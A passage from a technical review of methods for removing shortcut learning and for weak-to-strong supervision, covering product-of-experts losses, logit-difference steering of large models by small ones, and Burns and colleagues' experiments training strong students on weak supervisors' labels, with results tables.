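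Reweighting did worse than the product on an artificial shortcut that ruled out only one of the three labels. The weak model gave nearly every correct label a probability of about 50%, so reweighting gave all the examples similar weights. Accuracy without the shortcut's help was 70.4% with reweighting and 77.3% with the product.

He and colleagues measured success on HANS with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a model misses non-entailments or reports false ones. Training alongside a weak model built on word overlap raised BERT's F1 from 7.8 to 70.9 on examples like the doctor and the lawyer. On the other two types in HANS, it rose from 0.4 to 41.2 and from 11.9 to 61.0. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples fell from 84.5% to 81.7%. The accuracy of a much simpler strong model, which ignores word order, fell from 72.2% to 58.8%, presumably because it could learn little beyond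 what the weak model already covered.

### Letting a small model find the shortcut

Both teams had to know the shortcut in advance. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, instead trained TinyBERT, a model with 4 million parameters, on the same examples as the 110-million-parameter BERT, expecting such a small model to learn mostly shortcuts. To check, they sorted 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT got confidently wrong. It had labelled 46% of them as contradictions, and nearly all of these had a negation in the hypothesis. It had labelled another 51% as entailments, and most of these had many words shared between the premise and the hypothesis. TinyBERT had learned the two shortcuts that researchers already knew about.

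The table shows accuracy averaged over six runs. "Hard" examples are MNLI examples that a model can't label correctly from the hypothesis alone.

| Model and training | Ordinary MNLI | HANS, entailments | HANS, non-entailments | Hard MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT, ordinary loss | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% | 46.7% |
| BERT, ordinary loss | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% | 77.0% |
| BERT, product loss | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% | 76.5% |
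| BERT, product loss plus ordinary loss | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% | 77.6% |

The product loss doubled BERT's accuracy on non-entailments but lowered its accuracy on entailments by 17 points. Some of the gain on non-entailments therefore comes from answering "not entailed" more often, much as contrast made image models answer "Yes" more often. Over both halves of HANS, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.8%, about as much as with Clark and colleagues' hand-built weak model. The product loss did not improve accuracy on the hard MNLI examples.

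### When the weak model is right for good reasons

A weak model that has learned part of the real task is a poor choice, because the loss removes that part from the strong model too. Sanh and colleagues showed this by replacing TinyBERT with a larger weak model of 41 million parameters. BERT then scored 97% on HANS non-entailments, 3% on entailments and 28% on ordinary MNLI, which is worse than guessing among three labels. The larger weak model got most training examples right, so those examples hardly affected BERT. The examples it got confidently wrong affected BERT most, and BERT seems to have learned mainly to contradict its predictions. O'Brien and Lewis's fully trained weak model caused a milder version of this problem at decoding time.

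One remedy is to add some of the ordinary loss back in, as in the last row of the table. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on ordinary examples but gave up about half of the gain on non-entailments. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) proposes gradually flattening the weak model's probabilities during training, so that all examples end up counting more equally, but warns that a model trained this way may pick the shortcut up again. According to figures quoted by Sanh and colleagues, this method raised MNLI accuracy from 80.7% to 81.9% and lowered accuracy on HANS non-entailments from 55.2% to 47.1%.

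### When the weak model's confidence is wrong

How far the weak model pushes the strong model away from a shortcut depends on the weak model's probabilities, so these must also reflect how reliable the shortcut is. Suppose the only evidence is a cue that points to the correct one of two labels 75% of the time, but the weak model gives that label 95%. For the combined prediction to be 75%, the strong model must give the label a log-odds of 1.1 − 2.9 = −1.8, or a probability of about 14%. It therefore learns to favor the opposite label instead of ignoring the cue. If the weak model had given the label 75%, the strong model would have learned to give it 50%.

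Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, proved that inaccurate probabilities from the weak model can make the strong model worse. They also found that existing weak models were poorly calibrated, and that correcting their probabilities before training the strong model consistently improved accuracy on inference and fact-checking examples where the shortcut fails.

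A related problem arises when the strong model can tell that the weak one will be wrong. Clark and colleagues tested this with an artificial cue that was reliable in 80% of examples and random in the rest. A second marker, hidden from the weak model, showed whether the cue was reliable or random in each example. When the cue was random, the strong model gave the label it indicated an average probability of only 22.5%, although an unbiased model would give it a third. The strong model had learned to offset the weak model's contribution to the combined prediction, and its bias against that label remained after they removed the weak model.

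Clark and colleagues addressed this by letting the strong model learn how much weight to give the weak one on each example. In the same test, this raised the average to 34.5% and accuracy from 71.9% to 75.8%, compared with 78.9% for training without the shortcut. On a set of questions about images where the usual answers change between training and testing, it raised accuracy from 39.9% to 48.7%. However, the learned weight can shrink towards zero, leaving the weak model with almost no effect. Adding a penalty to prevent this raised accuracy on the image questions to 52.1%.

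### Tuning needs examples where the shortcut fails

Clark and colleagues had no separate examples on which the shortcut failed, so they chose the strength of that penalty using the test set itself, which they acknowledged was an important caveat. The same difficulty affects the choice of the weak model's size, the amount of ordinary loss and how quickly the weak model's influence fades. If we tune these on ordinary examples, we will tend to pick settings that keep the shortcut, because the shortcut works on those examples.

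Supervisors who know less than the model are in a worse position, because they may be unable to label the examples where the shortcut fails. Their labeling mistakes can also act as a bias, which is the subject of a later section.

### Later tests of the loss

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) reran the older methods five times each with BERT. The first three columns of the table average results across language inference, fact-checking and recognising duplicate questions. The last column gives average accuracy on data from new domains, which was not chosen to test a particular shortcut.

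| Training | Ordinary examples | Shortcut fails | Stress tests | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 87.8% | 50.7% | 63.1% | 69.3% |
| Product loss, known shortcut | 86.5% | 61.0% | 63.1% | not tested |
| Product loss, small weak model | 85.9% | 62.4% | 64.0% | 69.5% |
| Interpolated learning | 87.4% | 67.1% | 68.9% | 72.4% |

The product loss still helped considerably where the shortcut failed, but it gave almost no improvement on the stress tests or in new domains. It seems to correct a specific fault without making the model better at the task overall.

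Their own method, *interpolated learning*, also uses a small weak model, but only to sort the training examples into those it gets right and those it gets wrong. When the strong model trains on an example from the first group, the method blends that example's internal representation with that of an example from the second group that has the same label. The loss doesn't use the weak model's probabilities, so errors in the weak model's confidence matter much less.

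A model may still encode the shortcut even when the product loss changes its answers. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, used probes to measure how easily one could read the shortcut from a model's hidden states. The more strongly training pushed the model's answers away from the shortcut, the more its hidden states encoded it. This may be because a model has to represent a shortcut to counteract it.

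Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, reports that accuracy on SNLI fell only slightly, from 89.3% to 89.1%, while agreement with a weak model that saw only the hypothesis fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. Despite the title, the method gives less weight to every example on which the weak model is confident, whether right or wrong. The real product-of-experts loss emphasises the weak model's confident mistakes, so the result is only weak evidence about that loss.

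*Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) uses no weak model. Like the parameter-editing method for auditing, it keeps only the largest components of the change that fine-tuning made to each parameter matrix. Shortcuts depended mostly on the smaller components, so removing those components reduced reliance on shortcuts in every model and dataset tested, and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The method needs no labels or retraining, but it can't isolate the shortcut if that is all fine-tuning taught.

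### Weak-Driven Learning

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-Driven Learning*, use an older checkpoint to improve a language model's reasoning, with no particular shortcut in mind. Their method works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a base model in the ordinary way. The result is the strong model, and the base model is the weak one.
2. Measure both models' uncertainty on each training example. Favour examples on which the strong model is still unsure, with some extra weight for those on which its uncertainty has changed since the base model.
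3. For each token, average the two models' logits, and train on the correct token using the average.
4. Update both models, then keep only the strong one.

This method averages the two models' logits instead of adding them, so a weak model that favors the correct token, but less strongly than the strong model, lowers that token's combined probability. Suppose the strong model gives the correct token 0.99 and a wrong one 0.01, while the weak model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. In ordinary training, the push on the strong model's logit would be only 0.01. Averaging gives the correct token about 0.92, which leaves a push of 0.076. Half of that reaches the strong model, which is nearly four times the ordinary push. The strong model therefore continues to be trained against plausible wrong answers after ordinary training has almost stopped correcting them.

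The table compares the method with ordinary fine-tuning and, in each case, with the best of four other training methods. Scores are averages over six or seven mathematics tests and four coding tests.

| Base model | Maths: ordinary | Best other method | Weak-Driven | Code: ordinary | Best other method | Weak-Driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.4% | 55.1% | 56.3% | 39.0% | 41.0% | 42.3% |
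| Qwen3-4B | 64.2% | 66.6% | 69.1% | 48.5% | 51.5% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.9% | 70.8% | 72.8% | 53.8% | 55.0% | 56.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.7% | 52.1% | 54.1% | 26.4% | 28.1% | 30.3% |

The gains are consistent and require little extra computation. Training Qwen3-4B took 4 hours 49 minutes, against 4 hours 30 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning, and the finished model needs no extra computation to run. But each figure comes from a single training run, and the weak model accounts for only part of the gain. On three of the mathematics tests, the choice of examples alone raised Qwen3-4B's average from 54.4% to 56.3%, averaging the logits alone raised it to 58.2%, and the two together raised it to 59.9%.

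Freezing the weak base model, as in the original product loss, removed most of the benefit. Without selecting examples, accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 65.8% to 68.8% when both models learned, but fell to 63.2% when the base model stayed frozen. By Ai and colleagues' result, the frozen version trains the strong model towards a contrast with β = 1, which would also subtract the mathematics the base model already gets right.

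The choice of checkpoint mattered even more. With a weak model saved shortly before the strong one, accuracy on MATH500 fell to 48.4%. Tao and colleagues found the opposite at decoding time, where the closest weak model worked best. Chen and colleagues explain that similar models give each other little corrective signal, but that would account for a lack of improvement, not a drop of 17 points. Another possibility is that the loss constrains only the average of the two models, so they can change in opposite ways that cancel out in the average but hurt the strong model when it is used alone.

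It is also uncertain whether the method works by suppressing wrong answers. After training, the average logit of the incorrect tokens had fallen much more than the correct token's had risen, as this explanation predicts. But the strong model's average top probability also fell slightly, from 0.85 to 0.83, so its predictions hadn't become sharper overall.

Some of the gain may come from elicitation. Chen and colleagues compared their model with one trained by *direct preference optimisation*, a standard method that rewards correct solutions over incorrect ones. On MATH500, their model solved 75.3% of problems at the first attempt and the other model 70.9%. With eight attempts per problem, both solved about 87%, so their model found right answers more reliably but did not solve more of the problems overall. On the harder AIME problems, however, their model stayed ahead even with 64 attempts.

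All of this training used correct answers as targets. Chen and colleagues tested only tasks that usually have one right answer. They warn that the method could make a model overconfident on tasks where several answers are acceptable.

In a follow-up, Ai and colleagues from the same group replaced the correct answers with a stronger teacher's probabilities. One of the two learning models writes the solutions, and training then brings the average of both models' logits closer to the teacher's prediction for each token. Compared with earlier training that used a single model, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 63.0% to 68.5% with 4-billion-parameter models and from 52.1% to 58.5% with 1.7-billion-parameter ones. The comparison isn't clean, because the solution-writing model had been through earlier training and the smaller models were also trained on a much larger set of problems.

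After training, the model that started as the untrained base was better at 4 billion parameters, but the model that wrote the solutions was better at 1.7 billion. Ai and colleagues therefore recommend keeping both models and using validation problems to choose between them, which again requires known answers.

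## Steering a large model with the difference between two small ones

Training a strong model alongside a weak one means adjusting the strong model's parameters. That may be too expensive, or impossible if the developer keeps them private. An alternative is to fine-tune a small model, measure how the training changed its scores, and add that change to the large model's scores. The rule uses three models:

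score(i) = Lᵢ + β(tᵢ − uᵢ)

Here Lᵢ is the large model's logit for token i, and tᵢ and uᵢ are a small model's logits with and without fine-tuning. This is the DExperts formula, with the untuned small model in place of the anti-expert.

Replacing tᵢ with Lᵢ gives the two-model contrastive decoding rule, Lᵢ + β(Lᵢ − uᵢ), which works only if the difference between the large and small models reflects knowledge. In the three-model rule, the large model supplies the knowledge, and the small pair supplies only a change in behavior, such as answering the question that was asked. The large model's own errors stay the same size instead of growing by a factor of 1 + β, as they do in the two-model rule. Mistakes that both small models make equally cancel, but any mistake that fine-tuning added to the small model is multiplied by β and added to the large model's scores.

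The table adapts an example from *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023). The question is where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The probabilities are invented, and β is 1.

| Token | Large, untuned | Small, untuned | Small, tuned | Tuned ÷ untuned | Large × ratio | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
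| **Paris** | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Beijing | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 1.93 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The large model gives Paris a higher probability than Beijing but is likely to answer with the year of birth instead. The small tuned model gives the wrong place, Beijing. Fine-tuning raised the probabilities of both cities by about the same factor, so the small model's error nearly cancels in the difference between its tuned and untuned versions, and the combination answers "Paris". Subtracting the small untuned model from the large one at β = 1 would leave "1955" as the most likely answer, with a probability of 0.52.

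The example assumes that fine-tuning did not change the two cities' relative odds. If it had also shifted the small model's odds further toward the wrong answer, with Beijing at 0.95 and Paris at 0.03, the steered model would answer "Beijing" with a probability of 0.62.

### Why the difference acts as a reward

Suppose fine-tuning seeks answers y with a high reward r(y), but pays a penalty for moving away from the untuned model. With τ as the size of the penalty, it maximises

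Σ p(y) r(y) − τ Σ p(y) log(p(y) / p_untuned(y))

The second sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. Now define

p*(y) = p_untuned(y) × exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the first expression gives

τ log Z − τ Σ p(y) log(p(y) / p*(y))

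This is largest when p equals p*, so p* is the ideal tuned model, and its reward is

r(y) = τ log(p_tuned(y) / p_untuned(y)) + τ log Z

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so the log-ratio alone ranks the answers by reward. Direct preference optimisation uses this identity to replace the reward with the log-ratio, so it can train a model on pairs of better and worse answers without first training a separate reward model.

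Maximising the same reward with a large model, with a penalty of τ_L for moving away from its untuned version, gives

p(y) ∝ p_large(y) × (p_tuned(y) / p_untuned(y))^β, with β = τ/τ_L

This identity becomes the three-model rule when written in logits. It holds for complete answers, but applying it one token at a time is an approximation, because an exact method would have to consider every way the answer could continue. The identity also holds for any tuned model, however well or badly it was trained, so the "reward" is whatever the training favoured, which needn't be the truth.

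### Telling knowledge from style

Mitchell and colleagues used this arithmetic, which they call *emulated fine-tuning*, to separate what models learn in pretraining from what they learn in fine-tuning. They combined a large base model with the difference between two small models, and a small base model with the difference between two large ones. The models came from three families and had 7 to 180 billion parameters. GPT-4 checked the combined models' answers to everyday requests and to questions about science and history.

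More pretraining mostly made the answers more factual, while fine-tuning at a larger scale mostly made them more helpful. Steering a large base model with a small pair closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large tuned models. The small tuned model already answered in the right style, so the improvement probably reflects the large model's knowledge. GPT-4 judged the answers and agreed with human checkers on only 61% of them, although it was right in 77% of the disagreements that were examined more closely.

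In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) tested the same rule on standard benchmarks with β = 1 and called it *proxy-tuning*. They report that steering the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with pairs of 7-billion-parameter models closed 88% of the gap between the large model's untuned and chat versions.

That figure overstates how much knowledge the method brings out. The untuned model scored 9.6% on GSM8K without worked examples, far below what the older LLaMA-65B scored with them. Much of the gap therefore comes from the untuned model failing to give the expected kind of answer. The small tuned model alone is a better baseline because it has already learned the format. The last column of the table shows the share of the difference between that baseline and the directly tuned large model that steering closed.

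| Test and type of fine-tuning | Large, untuned | Small, tuned | Large, steered | Large, tuned directly | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, tuned on the task | 45.2% | 55.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% | 95% |
| GSM8K, tuned on the task | 9.6% | 40.6% | 53.9% | 67.9% | 49% |
| GSM8K, tuned for chat | 9.6% | 23.0% | 32.0% | 51.8% | 31% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice), tuned for chat | 42.3% | 55.9% | 59.2% | 68.3% | 27% |
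| CodexEval, tuned on code | 62.0% | 68.9% | 70.7% | 89.2% | 9% |
| DS-1000 (code), tuned on code | 43.9% | 53.6% | 50.6% | 67.6% | −21% |

TriviaQA gives the clearest evidence of knowledge that the small models lack. But the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 55.9% on it when steered, about the same as the small tuned model, so the large model may need to be much larger than the two small ones.

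On code, the steered model was barely better than the small one, or worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that general pretraining at a larger scale adds little once a model has specialised. Yet the large model did far better when it was trained on code directly, so it evidently learned things from that training that it couldn't get from the difference between the two small models.

"Tuning Language Models by Proxy" measured how much steering raised the probability of each chosen token, to see what the difference between the small models conveys. In GSM8K solutions, the average increase was 0.131 on the left of the equals sign, where the model decides what to calculate, and 0.056 on the right, where it gives the result. On TruthfulQA, the words with the largest increases often appeared in phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "is a common myth". In these examples, steering changed the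 model's approach and style.

When models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA questions, 85.1% of the steered model's answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 79.6% of the directly tuned model's. Liu and colleagues suggest that steering may preserve knowledge that direct tuning damages. But the directly tuned model scored 9 points higher on the multiple-choice version, which doesn't support that explanation.

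The difference between two small models can also transfer facts to a large one. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues further trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on news articles retrieved for a set of questions about recent events. This raised its accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. Adding the difference between the trained and original models' scores to GPT-3.5's scores raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. The new knowledge came from the small model, so this is closer to teaching than to elicitation. The same method can also transfer unwanted behaviour.

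### Adjusting the strength at every token

A fixed β gives the difference between the small models the same weight at every token, whether or not it is useful there. *On Giant's Shoulders* (Fan, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduces *dynamic logit fusion*, which chooses a new β for each token. It measures how far fine-tuning moved the small model's distribution for the next token, then finds the β that moves the large model's distribution about as far. The method therefore assumes that fine-tuning would change both models by similar amounts.

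They tested it on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, using pairs of small models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. The scores for the directly tuned model come from ordinary full fine-tuning.

| Test | Small pair | Small, tuned | Large, untuned | Steered, β = 1 | Steered, varying β | Large, tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 1.1B | 33.7% | 36.4% | 48.7% | 53.8% | 56.4% |
| TriviaQA | 7B | 52.1% | 36.4% | 52.8% | 57.1% | 56.4% |
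| GSM8K | 1.1B | 12.5% | 6.9% | 16.9% | 18.3% | 47.2% |
| GSM8K | 7B | 37.1% | 6.9% | 37.7% | 39.3% | 47.2% |
| MMLU | 1.1B | 37.3% | 51.3% | 39.9% | 48.3% | 57.9% |
| MMLU | 7B | 56.2% | 51.3% | 56.2% | 57.2% | 57.9% |

The first row is a good example of elicitation. The tiny tuned model lacks most of the answers and the large untuned model doesn't give them in the required form, but together they score at least 17 points more than either alone. In mathematics, the large model steered by the same tiny pair scored far below its directly tuned version, so a way of answering trivia seems easier to transfer than a way of solving problems.

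Steering with a pair that is too weak can make the large model worse. On MMLU, the large model did worse with the 1.1-billion-parameter pair than with no steering, and varying β reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. Steering with four 7-billion-parameter specialists at once lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 36.5% to 22.5%.

Fan and colleagues say that their method closes 96.4% of the performance gap with the 7-billion-parameter pair, but that figure is the steered model's average score (46.1) divided by the directly tuned model's (47.8). The method closes 90% of the gap when measured from the untuned model's average (29.9), and about 54% when measured from the small tuned model's (44.1).

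### Choosing between passages instead of tokens

Adding logits requires a shared vocabulary and access to the large model's scores. Hayase and colleagues removed the first requirement by working in bytes, and their steered Llama model did better than both its untuned version and the small tuned model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, removed both by having the large model write the text and using the small pair only to choose between passages:

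1. Keep several unfinished answers.
2. Have the large model continue each one in several ways, for a fixed number of tokens.
3. Score every result by the small tuned model's log-probability minus the small untuned model's.
4. Keep the highest-scoring ones and repeat until the answers are complete, then return the best.

Step 3 uses the log-ratio as a reward. The log-ratio of an unfinished answer also estimates how good the finished answer is likely to be, so the search can drop poor openings early.

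Zhou and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 requests against its own. Guided by a pair of 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct's win rate rose from 34.4% to 37.9%, and a GPT-3.5 model's rose from 16.0% to 20.1%. The small tuned model won only about 10% of the time on its own, so the large models weren't simply imitating it. Neither large model had a directly tuned version to compare with.

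In smaller experiments with 124-million-parameter guides, adding logits at each token worked best for making film reviews positive, if the strength was carefully chosen. Swapping a word like "hate" for "love" is often enough to change a review's sentiment. For summaries, choosing between passages worked much better than adding logits and nearly matched direct tuning.

All these tests measured what readers or a reward model would prefer, and Zhou and colleagues left open whether the search helps on questions with right and wrong answers. The search can find a right answer only if the large model writes one and the small pair favours it over the alternatives. Both conditions become harder to meet as questions exceed the small models' abilities. Song, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Well Begun is Half Done*, rely less on the small model, which drafts only the opening of an answer before the large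 model takes over.

### Passing on a way of reasoning

Reasoning models suit this approach because training seems to change relatively little of what they write. Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, took 50 mathematics solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. They fed each solution to the untuned version, whose prediction for the next token matched the solution more than 95% of the time. The differences were mostly at words that begin a check, a correction or a new approach. This figure overstates how similar the models are, since the untuned model always saw the trained model's text up to that point. But it suggests that a small model could supply the missing words.

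They then added the difference between two 14-billion-parameter models to the untuned 32-billion-parameter model. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) tried a much smaller pair of 1.5-billion-parameter models on a similar large model. In *ProxyThinker*, Xiao, Koo and colleagues (2025) applied the rule to models that reason about pictures, using pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. The table compares their results, all for large models with 32 billion parameters.

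| Study | Test | Large, untuned | Small, tuned | Large, steered | Large, tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | MATH500 | 68.6% | 78.2% | 80.7% | 81.3% |
| | AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 14.4% | 18.3% | 27.6% |
| | OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 33.1% | 42.9% | 43.5% | 44.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | AIME 2025 | 8.3% | 18.8% | 19.2% | 35.0% |
| | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 36.9% | 28.9% | 41.8% | 55.6% |
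| | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 48.3% | 36.2% | 54.1% | 75.4% |
| Xiao and colleagues | MathVision (mathematics with pictures) | 38.4% | 25.3% | 40.8% | 40.5% |
| | MMMU (many subjects, with pictures) | 67.5% | 56.2% | 67.1% | 65.6% |

Steering nearly always beat the small tuned model, but sometimes by very little. Ouyang and colleagues calculate that steering recovered 95% of the benefit of training the large model on MATH500, but the tuned 14-billion-parameter model achieved most of that gain on its own. Zhang and colleagues' steered model did hardly better on AIME 2025 than a tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters.

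GPQA and MathVision are more informative because the small tuned model scored below the untuned large one. The small model can't have supplied much of the missing knowledge, but its tendency to check and backtrack still helped the large model use knowledge it already had. On MMMU, which depends more on stored knowledge, neither steering nor training the large model directly brought any gain.

Longer answers alone don't explain the improvement. When Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" each time a large model was about to stop, it continued but often repeated the same conclusion. Adding a long worked example to the prompt also lengthened the answers but lowered accuracy. The steered model often changed its approach or checked intermediate results, although it sometimes invented contradictions or failed to recover from a wrong assumption.

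A small model's accuracy doesn't determine how well it guides a larger one. Xiao and colleagues trained one 2-billion-parameter model on example answers and another by reinforcement learning. The first scored 61.0% on questions about depth, distance and counting in pictures, and the second scored 58.4%. But the first left a 7-billion-parameter model's score unchanged at about 62.5%, while the second raised it to 66.3%. The pair that helped on MathVision in the table also lowered the 72-billion-parameter version's score from 38.1% to 36.2%.

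Some of this guidance is hard to call weak. Zhang and colleagues' small model had learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, which is far larger than the model that the small one guided. Ouyang and colleagues' small models had learned from rewards for correct answers. As with probes, a supervisor would have to train the small model on easier problems, and these experiments don't show how well its reasoning would carry over to harder ones.

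### Shortening the reasoning

Current reasoning models have the opposite fault of checking too much. *DoubtLess*, from October 2026, reduces this with a single small model, without any fine-tuning. At each step, the small model reads the text so far under two instructions, one to be brief and one to double-check everything. The method then adds the difference to the large model's logits:

score(i) = Lᵢ + β(briefᵢ − verboseᵢ), with β = 5

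The method chooses only among tokens to which the large model already assigns high probability. Steering doesn't change the large model's score for the token that ends its reasoning, and the model writes the final answer without steering.

Guiding Qwen3-32B with the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 shortened its reasoning by 31% across 528 problems in mathematics, science and programming. Accuracy was 0.9 points lower, a difference small enough to be chance. A control kept the size of every adjustment but applied it to a randomly chosen likely token. This changed the length by only 1%, so the shortening comes from the direction the small model supplies, not from disturbing the scores. Reversing the direction made the reasoning 26% longer on AIME 2025.

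The small model seems to affect only when the large model stops checking its answer. Most of the tokens saved came after the correct answer had first appeared. Using Qwen3-32B as its own guide, at β = 1, shortened the AIME reasoning by 26%, compared with 29% for the small model, so the guide doesn't need to be able to solve the problems.

The steering strength, β, still has to be chosen carefully. The experimenters chose β = 5 using competition problems with known answers. Doubling it to 10 lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 by 7.8 points. Keeping β at 5 but using a guide with 4 billion parameters made the reasoning 59% shorter and cut accuracy from 72.2% to 52.2%.

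## Training a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels

In the steering methods above, small models adjust a large model's scores while it generates text. A small model can also label examples for the large model to learn from, as human supervisors do. Training on these labels moves the large model towards the small model's answers, whereas contrastive decoding moves it away from them by subtracting the small model's scores. In both cases, researchers hope the result will reflect what only the large model knows.

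### The original experiment

Burns and colleagues set up the standard version of the experiment:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels for half of the examples. This model is the *weak supervisor*.
2. Have it label the other half, mistakes included.
3. Fine-tune a large model, the *student*, on those labels.
4. Fine-tune a second copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the *ceiling*, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision.

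They score the student by the *performance gap recovered*:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A score of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a score of 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels. In the earlier figures from Goel and colleagues, the supervisors averaged 79.2% and the ceiling was 86.3%. The students reached 82.5%, so they recovered 3.3 of the 7.1 points, or 46%.

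A student can outperform its supervisor even though training rewards it for reproducing the supervisor's labels, including the errors. One reason may be that the labels only need to elicit what the large model already knows. Small models' mistakes also seem hard to copy. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to learn them.

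But students copied some of the supervisor's errors. They usually agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. When the gap between the models was wide, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the share of the gap recovered by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

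### Results by task

The experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. They covered three kinds of task. The 22 language tasks were questions with two possible answers, such as whether an answer to a science question is right. In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best move. In *reward modelling*, it had to predict which of two assistant replies a person preferred.

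| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors; often over 50% for the largest students | An extra term in the loss, described below |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; over 40% for some closely matched pairs | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | About 10%; almost never over 20% | First training the student on the conversations without the ratings, which added 10 to 20 points |

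Of the three tasks, reward modelling is the closest to how developers supervise assistants, and it had the worst results. In chess, some strong models trained on labels from very weak supervisors did worse than the same models without fine-tuning, so training on weak labels can also hide an ability the model already shows.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why even these results may be too optimistic. First, future models will probably be good at predicting what people would say, so they may copy human errors more readily than these students copied a small model's errors. Second, the pretraining text contained many examples of people doing similar tasks, and knowledge that no one has written down may be harder to elicit.

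### Letting the student keep its own verdict

The extra term is the *auxiliary confidence loss*. It changes the target that the student learns from:

target = (1 − c) × supervisor's probability + c × student's own verdict

The verdict is 1 if the student's probability is above a cut-off that splits each batch of examples in half, and 0 otherwise. The weight c rises from 0 to its maximum over the first fifth of training. The maximum is 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest.

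Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.70, the student gives it 0.20, and the cut-off is 0.5. Plain training would pull the student towards 0.70. With c at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175, so training slightly lowers the student's probability of "yes". Even if the supervisor gave "yes" a probability of 1, the target would be only 0.25, still below the cut-off. The supervisor's labels can therefore change the student's answer early in training, while c is small, but hardly at all later.

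With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students it did slightly worse than plain training. It also failed on some datasets where larger models do worse even with correct labels.

Like subtraction, the confidence loss favours the strong model where the two models differ. The strong model is more often the right one: in the earlier figures from Goel and colleagues, when only one of the two is right, it is the strong model about three times as often as the weak one. But when the supervisor alone is right, both methods make the strong model more confident in its error. If "yes" is the right answer in the example, the loss lowers the student's probability of "yes" from 0.20 to 0.175, and subtracting the supervisor's scores at β = 0.5 would lower it to 0.08.

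### A bias that nobody can name

Burns and colleagues describe the task as a hard case of removing bias from training data. The labels are biased because the supervisor lacks ability, and its errors depend on the example, so they don't average out like random noise. Researchers could identify the word-overlap shortcut and build a weak model around it, but in this task nobody knows what the supervisor gets wrong.

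The loss that trains a strong model alongside a frozen weak one can't solve this problem by itself, because it trains the strong model on whatever the weak model's predictions don't account for in the labels. If the labels are the weak model's own probabilities, nothing is left to learn, and the strong model would learn to give every answer the same probability.

Burns and colleagues tried a related method, setting the student's target in proportion to the product of the two models' probabilities. In early tests on two language tasks, this beat plain training but did much worse than the confidence loss. It also multiplies by the weak model's probability, whereas contrastive decoding divides by it.

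Another approach is to discard the labels that are probably wrong. Burns and colleagues kept only the labels the supervisor was most confident in, but this helped only when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead trains a small network on the supervisor's hidden states to predict whether each label is correct. Students trained on the labels that passed this filter did nearly as well as students trained on correct labels. Each student can then supervise a stronger one, and the gains build up along the chain. But like the probes in earlier sections, the filter needs training labels already known to be right or wrong, and the reported results cover only new data from the same domain.

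Training on weak labels may also improve a student's hidden states more than its answers. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train probes on the models' hidden states. The probes averaged 72% accuracy on the original large models. On models fine-tuned on weak labels they averaged 78%, well above the accuracy of those models' own answers. Full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82%. Training on weak labels had made the right answer easier to read from the hidden states, even where the student's output repeated the supervisor's mistake.

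### Training on contrasted text

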